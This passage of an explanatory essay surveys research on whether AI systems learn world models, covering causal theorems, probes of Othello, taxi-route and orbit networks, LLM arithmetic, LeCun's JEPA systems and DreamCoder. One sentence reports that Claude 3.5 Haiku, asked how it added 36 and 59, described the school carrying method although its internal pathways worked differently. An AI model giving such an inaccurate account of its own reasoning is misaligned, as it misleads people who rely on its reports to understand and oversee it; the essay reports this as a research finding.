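The lamps show how this works. Suppose that an agent can pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if lamp Y is on. Before anyone checks Y, an experimenter switches X on with probability q, and otherwise switches Y itself off. The agent knows q but doesn't see which of the two happened. Let p be the probability that Y is on after someone switches X on. The ticket is worth buying when:

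q × p > 0.25, or q > 0.25/p

A good agent starts to buy when q passes 0.25 if there is a wire (p = 1), and when q passes 0.5 if there is a hidden sensor (p = 0.5). An observer who raises q slowly can therefore work out p from the value of q at which the agent starts to buy. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole network of causes, including those the agent cannot observe.

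Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem accounts for these through regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible decisions. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find approximately optimal decisions.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that cope with only a few changes, although Richens and Everitt expect that such agents would still need part of the causal model. It also doesn't cover agents whose best decision is the same whatever happens in the environment. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a gambler buys a ticket. Many of the tasks that people want AI agents to do don't meet that assumption. Richens and Everitt thought that they could extend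 the proof to such tasks, and the reference list of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) includes a later paper whose title describes that extension.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do change their environment. This time, the agents face a single environment but different goals. Each goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

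The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals of up to n steps. The theorem says that an observer can then calculate the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent falls 10 per cent short of the best. For goals of 10 steps, the error is at most 0.25, which is not very informative. For 100 steps it is at most 0.075, and for 1,000 steps at most 0.024. An agent that can carry out long plans therefore needs accurate predictions, even if it often fails.

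Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error for goals of 100 steps can be almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability. So an agent may be very capable by this standard and still know little about accidents that happen once in a thousand attempts.

The recovery method uses either-or goals. For example, a robot might have a button that sometimes opens a door. An observer gives it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or raise its right arm and have the door open more than k times. If k is 20 and the door usually opens, the robot should raise its right arm. If it switches to the left arm when k reaches 70, the door must open on about 70 per cent of presses. More presses would give a more precise estimate, so the theorem is more informative about agents with long plans.

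Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that chooses each action only for its immediate result needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each is to succeed. If one button opens a door more often than another, the agent will press that button whether the probabilities are 90 and 60 per cent or 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of these probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

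The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that the rules never change, and that every situation can be reached from every other. Offices and hospitals don't meet these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to relax the first one.

### What the theorems leave open

The two theorems require different knowledge. An agent that pursues many goals in a fixed environment needs to predict the results of its own actions, but it doesn't necessarily need to know which of two things that happen together causes the other. If it can't touch either lamp, it may only need to know that the lamps always agree. It would need to know about the wire if someone else might interfere with X. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than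 coping with new goals, so the 2024 theorem comes closest to requiring an explanatory model.

Even that theorem concerns only the information a system contains, not how its parts are built. In principle, an enormous table could list the best decision for every possible change in the environment. An observer could recover the causes from the table, so the table would count as containing a causal model, although no part of it represents a lamp or a wire. No real system could store such a table for a complicated environment, and a compact model of the causes would be one way to avoid storing it. But the theorems don't address efficiency. Finding out what a network has inside requires experiments on the network.

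The theorems also don't guarantee that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. The causal hierarchy theorem applies here again. An agent that must handle the lamps after someone interferes with them has to know whether there is a wire, and it cannot learn this just by watching them. It needs an experiment, a report of one, or a helpful assumption. This is true of a transformer and of any design that might replace it.

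Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to build systems with an explicit world model. If every general agent has to learn such a model anyway, they argue, a design that learns it directly may need less data and plan better. This is plausible, but the theorem also suggests that an ordinary network trained on enough long tasks would have to form a world model without anyone building one in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, but it leaves the choice of design open and tries both a separate world model and a single system that predicts and acts.

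## Do networks trained to predict discover the rule behind their data?

The theorems about capable agents do not settle whether ordinary training will produce one. Several research groups have therefore studied networks trained to predict data from a known source, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. Because the researchers know the rule behind the data, they can check whether the network has found it.

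### Why correct predictions are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that a program can score well without having learned the rules. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

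Researchers therefore use harder tests. They can change the conditions, for example by forcing a detour on a network that gives directions. They can test transfer by training the network a little further to predict a related quantity, such as the force on a planet instead of its position. They can also intervene by changing the numbers inside the network that seem to represent a fact and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Without an intervention, it is hard to tell whether the network uses a fact that it contains.

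### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do the same on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

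One network trained on sums soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it added numbers by rotation. It represented a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. To add b, it turned through a further angle w·b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

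cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last part of the network then gave every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because a + b − c is then either 0 or 113, and 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 on this clock. With k = 14, 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps away and eight steps at this k almost complete a full turn. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

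Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those waves reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they deleted only the signals for the five waves from the last hidden layer, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

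The training method determined whether the network learned this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions with small weights. The wave algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised list. It formed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the same design only memorised its training examples.

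Attention doesn't seem to be essential either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same kind of wave solution in a simple two-layer network without attention. But networks don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

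This is the clearest case of a network replacing a list of answers with a general method. The task was also very easy, with 113 numbers, no noise and an exact rule. Each number in the unseen sums had almost certainly appeared in training in other combinations, so the network never faced an unfamiliar kind of input.

### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million random games. Nobody told the network the rules or that there was a board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorising, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any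 games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then looked for the board with probes, which are small separate models that learn to read a given fact from a network's internal numbers. Their best probe identified squares as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7 per cent, but a simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) discovered why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A linear probe using those labels was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

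Both teams also changed the network's internal numbers as if one disc belonged to the other player, but left the list of moves alone. Judged against this altered board, the network's predictions would have contained 2.7 errors on average if it had not used its internal board. With the intervention by Nanda and colleagues, the average was 0.10. Li and colleagues' intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network used its internal board to predict moves, and that it could do so outside the conditions of its training.

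Later studies support the finding, with some qualifications. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found a recognisable board in models of several designs. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. They suspect it has shortcuts for nearly full boards.

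The training data also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained the network on about 110,000 championship games instead, its first choice of move was illegal 5 per cent of the time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues later replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. The two networks had the same design, but the random games were far more numerous as well as more varied, so the comparison can't show whether quantity or variety made the difference.

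### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and trained transformers to predict each turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

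The network produced far fewer valid routes when some of its turns were changed. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn, only 69 per cent of its routes were valid. With a 10 per cent chance, only 8 per cent were. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

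Another test compared two routes that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the same turns were legal after both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and needed flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

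Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal numbers and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from these numbers, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there. Probes also predicted with 89 per cent accuracy which intersection a legal turn would lead to. The researchers then changed the taxi's encoded position to another intersection next to its destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in most trials.

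Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their vectors overlap. The signal for the taxi's current position weakens when a journey has lasted at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away, a situation that made up only 0.1 per cent of training. The vector for a different intersection can then outweigh that signal, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

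To test this, they artificially strengthened the correct position signal. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the journeys with detours still failed, so either the repair was incomplete or something else was also wrong.

Both teams may be right about what they measured. The reconstructed map reflects everything the network needs to drive, including keeping track of its position, while the probes test only the network's internal map. For an AI system that has to act, being unable to use a good map reliably is still a serious weakness. Whether the fault lies in the map or in tracking position matters mainly to developers, because more training on long journeys may fix a tracking problem without a new design.

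The networks trained on shortest routes lacked a good map. In the two that Beckmann and colleagues examined, only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections met the standard, compared with 99.6 per cent in the random-walk network. One of the two had the same size and design as the random-walk network, so the data must explain most of the difference. Shortest routes show the turns a good driver takes, whereas random walks also show where the other turns lead, much as an experiment does.

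### How the inductive-bias probe works

A network's directions or moves are its output on the task it trained for, but in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a trained network learns something new. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can often guess the rest of a pattern from a few measurements because those laws rule out most other guesses. If a network has learned the same laws, they should guide its guesses too. The team calls its test an inductive-bias probe, but it involves retraining the whole network rather than reading its internal numbers.

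It is easiest to follow for a counter that starts at the left end of a row of five squares. A network reads sequences of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict legal next moves. The probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers state what should matter. Here it is only the counter's current square, so "right" and "right, right, left" are equivalent.
2. They invent a small task that depends on nothing else. They toss a coin to label each square 0 or 1, then give 100 sequences the label of the square on which they end.
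3. They train a copy of the network on those 100 examples and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 such tasks, using a new copy each time.
4. They compare the answers. Sequences that end on the same square should receive the same label in every task, and sequences that end on different squares should often receive different ones.

The results are two scores, one for treating equivalent sequences alike and one for telling different squares apart. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both models had predicted legal moves perfectly, but the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Recurrent designs also did better than the transformer in the other versions of this task. This is evidence that design can matter, but not that explanatory designs in particular are better, because the LSTM is a statistical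 learner too.

Every design did poorly on Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that networks they had retrained to draw the board often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They suggest that the networks group positions by which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, which also had an accurate map, so grouping does not prove that a network lacks a better representation. Pretraining on moves also helped with new questions. A pretrained transformer could learn to say which player had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent without pretraining.

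### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are exact.

According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In the inductive-bias probe, the network often treated orbits as similar when these quantities were very different, and as different when these quantities were similar.

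The researchers also retrained the network to predict forces, giving it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, on the forces the network predicted. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which leaves out the distance between the bodies. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was used on predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

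A possible objection to this test is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not have learned from positions because that mass cancels out of the equation for the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the retraining, so only distance varied within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was still wrong, so hidden masses probably don't explain the failure.

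They ran a smaller version on three LLMs from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to fill in the rest. Someone who thinks of gravity can do this easily. The masses are constant, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant too. Two points in the published example are:

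(26.06² + 7.01²) × 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0212

(26.04² + 7.08²) × 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0212

At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the answer should therefore be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and a newer model with a harness could write a program to test many formulas.

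### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure partly on how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for two intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained network's token vectors, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this badly will have difficulty calculating the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

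They gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. It then predicted well and represented the shape of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but represented force less accurately, at about 0.9. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

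Finally, Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions the network could use from 100 to 2. Force could then be read from the network with an R² of 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

| Change | What kind of change is it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary numbers instead of 7,000 intervals | Mainly data format, although it also requires a different error measure and different input and output layers |
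| Noise in the past positions | Training |
| A view of only two past positions | Design, because it limits what attention can reach. Training on very short sequences could have a similar effect. |

A short calculation shows why the last change works. If Δt is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, its next position r is approximately:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

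The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force to predict the next one. The researchers chose to give it two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form, so they supplied part of the discovery.

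The network would also fail the doubled Sun test. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated Sun the same mass. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity but not the Sun's mass, so the network would predict the same motion around a Sun twice as heavy. A network that sees a longer stretch of the orbit could learn to work out the mass if it varied in the training data. Seeing a longer stretch also made predictions far ahead more accurate, so aiming only for accurate predictions would not have led to the version with forces.

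Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never produces an explicit law, and that their probes found force only because they knew to look for it. Reading force from a network's internal numbers is also an easier test than Vafa and colleagues' test, which required the network itself to predict forces after a little retraining. Liu and colleagues' study does show that modest changes can alter what a transformer represents. They conclude that designers must constrain AI systems to search for simple local mechanisms, but only one of their three changes clearly changed the design. It removed information from an ordinary transformer and added no new part for building explanations.

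### Rules of thumb in large language models

LLMs are much harder to analyze than these small networks, and researchers usually study one narrow ability at a time. Several have found that LLMs do arithmetic with a collection of partial methods. A 2024 study by Nikankin and others, cited by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, found that language models use a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

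In other studies, models look more like the network with the 113-hour clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized LLMs represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by rotation. The Anthropic team also asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

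A model that has such a representation may not use it consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave earlier LLMs puzzles about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others in which language models formed useful representations from their input but sometimes failed to use them.

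The line between a rule and a set of rules of thumb is not sharp, though. Each of the clock network's five waves is unreliable alone, and one hardly distinguishes 37 from 45, but together they give the right answer for practically every sum. The Othello network may be similar. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others describes it as another bag of heuristics, made of many small rules that each cover part of the board. Yet together those rules produce a board that is almost always correct, and the network uses it even in positions that no game could reach. The orbit network's partial methods also worked together well enough to predict positions, but they failed when the task changed to predicting force.

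## What would an explanatory design look like, and what has one achieved?

Liu and colleagues used their knowledge of Newton's law to guide their orbit network towards forces. A system with an explanatory design would have to look for such mechanisms itself. Yann LeCun wants to achieve this with systems that learn abstract descriptions of what a camera sees and use them to plan. Other researchers have built systems that write short programs or weigh explicit theories against the evidence.

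### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), starts from a difficulty with video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite and fairly short. But the number of possible colour pictures of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that nobody knows how to handle a probability distribution over all possible video frames.

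Most of that detail doesn't matter anyway. Someone watching a car pass a tree can predict where the car will be in a second but not where each leaf will be. A JEPA system is supposed to keep the car and discard the leaves. It has two networks, and one training step works like this:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a vector z₁ that describes the scene.
2. The predictor takes z₁ and an action, such as "move the arm left", and calculates a guess ẑ₂ for the next description.
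3. The encoder turns the next observation into its actual description, z₂.
4. The training program changes the weights to reduce the distance between ẑ₂ and z₂.

There is an easy way to cheat. If the encoder gives every scene the same description, the predictor can always repeat it and the error is zero, but the descriptions are useless. Researchers call this collapse. In Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, the remedy is a second term in the training error:

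error = ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² + λ·R

R measures how far the distribution of the descriptions is from a bell curve. The program projects a batch of descriptions onto 1,024 random directions and tests the distribution's shape along each one. If the descriptions collapsed and became identical, they would form a single spike in every direction, and R would be large. The number λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight given to R.

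The trained system can then plan. It receives a picture of the goal, encodes it, and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. Suppose a gripper has to move 10 cm to the right. The software draws random moves of up to 13 cm in either direction and keeps the best three, which might be 7, 9 and 12 cm to the right. Their average is about 9.3 cm, so the next round draws moves close to that. After several rounds, the robot makes the best move found, takes a new picture and plans again.

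### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The largest published test of this idea on robots is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta that included LeCun. The team trained an encoder with about 1 billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each video and predicting descriptions of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and records of the arm's movements.

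The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with no practice there and no reward. The comparison model, Octo, learned by imitating more than a million robot trajectories before further training on the same collection of robot data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
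| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These differences are large, but each figure is an average of only 20 attempts, so a result of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 per cent.

V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took 4 minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. Moving a cup took 18 planning steps, so V-JEPA 2 needed about five minutes of planning and Cosmos would have needed over an hour.

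The system depended on human help that the success rates don't reflect. For each pick-and-place task, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Without the intermediate pictures, the robot would have to plan further ahead. Assran and colleagues report that predictions become less accurate with every step, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

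LeCun often argues for learning from video by comparing a chatbot with a child. In Paris in July 2026, he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as much video and still failed to grasp a box in three attempts out of four, so a great deal of video was not enough with this design. The model may also need to learn from action, as a child does by touching things and seeing what happens.

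### What has AMI Labs produced?

After leaving Meta, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris to develop these systems. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months.

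LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted at the time that AMI had no research result in its own name either. It pointed instead to VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers had published in December 2025. VL-JEPA reportedly matched slightly larger competitors on visual understanding with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In September 2026, Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a Saudi newspaper article based on TechCrunch's reporting, described AMI as still in the research stage. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat gave no product plans or timetable.

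Much of the public progress on JEPA in 2026 has come from LeCun's university collaborators. *LeWorldModel* lists affiliations with New York University, Brown University, Mila and a Samsung laboratory, but not AMI. Its system has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as an earlier system that relies on a large ready-made image encoder. It did better than that system at pushing a block into position, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. On the simplest task, finding a way between two rooms, it did worse than both of the JEPA systems it was compared with.

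Maes and colleagues also checked what the descriptions contained. A linear probe predicted a block's position from them with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with a correlation of 0.90. The system's prediction error rose sharply when an object in a video suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. This is roughly the pattern LeCun wants, with positions kept and surface details mostly ignored. Maes and colleagues concede that planning still works only over short periods.

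Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes two further late-May preprints from LeCun's circle. One contains a formal proof about JEPA, and the other presents a benchmark on which current world models were brittle.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also used a short calculation to argue that LLMs have no future as a route to human-level intelligence. Let e be the chance that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

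P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no errors. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about 0.005 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions fit current models poorly. Many tokens can't ruin an answer, because another word would have done as well. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens involve a decision that matters, the same error rate gives a 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent, chance of a correct answer.

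Models can also notice mistakes. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.1 per cent at each token, and that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability 2 per cent at each token. In the long run, departures and recoveries must balance. If s is the share of the time spent on the right track:

s × 0.001 = (1 − s) × 0.02

s = 0.02/0.021 ≈ 95 per cent

In this version, the chance of ending on the right track settles near 95 per cent, however long the answer becomes. This figure depends on the recovery rate. If that rate were also 0.1 per cent, the chance would settle at 50 per cent.

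Evidence from reasoning models supports the second calculation. In the *s1* experiment, a model solved slightly more competition problems when it was made to keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. LeCun's formula implies that extra tokens can only reduce accuracy, but his argument describes a model that must finish its answer without checking any of it.

JEPA systems have the same problem. When they plan several steps ahead, each predicted description becomes the input for the next prediction, and both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel lose accuracy as the plan gets longer. To limit this, they carry out only the first part of a plan, observe again and replan. A coding agent that runs its tests after every change corrects itself similarly.

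LeCun has another objection that doesn't depend on the formula. He says that a pure LLM never searches for a solution, and that systems which generate many answers and pick the best do a very primitive kind of search. He thinks systems should search over abstract descriptions rather than words, which could well be more efficient for moving a robot arm. But he also says that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may meet, and GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against that claim.

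### Is JEPA an explanatory design?

LeCun calls a world model causal because it predicts the results of actions, which puts it at the level Pearl calls "doing". But LeCun also describes predictive systems for science as "not necessarily models that explain anything", and values them because they are accurate and fast.

His own example, the gas law, shows the difference. The law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P to its volume V, the amount n and the temperature T, with R a constant. If the temperature in a sealed container doubles from 300 to 600 kelvin, the pressure doubles, and we can calculate this without knowing where any molecule is. The law is an excellent abstract description, but it stops working when the gas is highly compressed, and it doesn't explain why. A theory of molecules can explain this, since it includes the fact that molecules take up space and attract each other.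 JEPA is designed to learn descriptions like the gas law. Training might lead it to something like molecules, but only if they help it predict.

JEPA is also less of a new design than its name suggests. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers. The biggest change is in the training objective, which is to predict descriptions instead of pixels or tokens. When Maes and colleagues replaced their transformer encoder with an older kind of image network, the results remained competitive. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites work attributing JEPA's success at planning to the use of actions as input and prediction in the space of descriptions. The way the networks fit together is a design choice, but if a JEPA system reached AGI, that would mainly show that predicting tokens had been the wrong objective. We still wouldn't know whether AGI needs parts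 built to represent causes.

LeCun's group has begun to add such structure. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun accept that an ordinary world model can't determine what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. One example from the paper, described in Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, is a boat on a river with a hidden current. The boat steers left and lands two metres downstream of where the model predicted. To find where it would have landed if it had steered right, the method adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right.

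This is exact if the effects of steering and current add together. If they interact, the error grows with the square of the time step, so a rule that is wrong by 4 cm over one second should be wrong by about 1 cm over half a second. The researchers assumed this structure because physics supports it, so the network didn't have to learn it.

*WhatIf* (2026) applies a related approach to robots that handle objects. Even complete knowledge of what actions do can't settle individual cases, so its system also represents which objects affect which others and estimates hidden properties, such as mass and friction, from what happened. This system is closer to an explanatory design than V-JEPA 2 is.

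### Systems that write programs

A program can be an explanatory model in a more literal sense, because its parts can stand for separate causes and a person can read them. Programs are also easy to combine. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* illustrates this with two equations, y = 3x + 4 and x = 15 + z. Substituting the second into the first gives y = 3z + 49, a relationship that neither equation contained. Two trained neural networks can't be combined this way unless someone has arranged for their numbers to represent the same things.

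Finding the right program is the hard part. With 20 choices at each step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs. Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues addressed this problem with DreamCoder, a 2021 system that repeats a cycle of three stages.

DreamCoder first tries to solve a set of tasks, each given as examples of inputs and outputs, by searching for short programs that reproduce them. Then it looks for pieces that several solutions share, names them and adds them to its library. It keeps a new piece if that makes the library and the solutions shorter overall. For example, if five programs contain the same 12-symbol procedure for doing something to every item in a list, writing it out each time takes 60 symbols, while defining it once and calling it by name takes 17.

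In the third stage, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which pieces a task's solution will need. A few dozen solved tasks are too few to train on, so it also creates practice tasks, the "dreams" in its name, by running random programs assembled from its library.

A library shortens the program that has to be found, and a guide reduces the choices at each step. If the library's named pieces reduce a ten-step program to four steps, with 25 pieces to choose from, the search falls from 10 trillion programs to 390,625. If the guide can then narrow each step to three likely pieces, only 81 programs remain.

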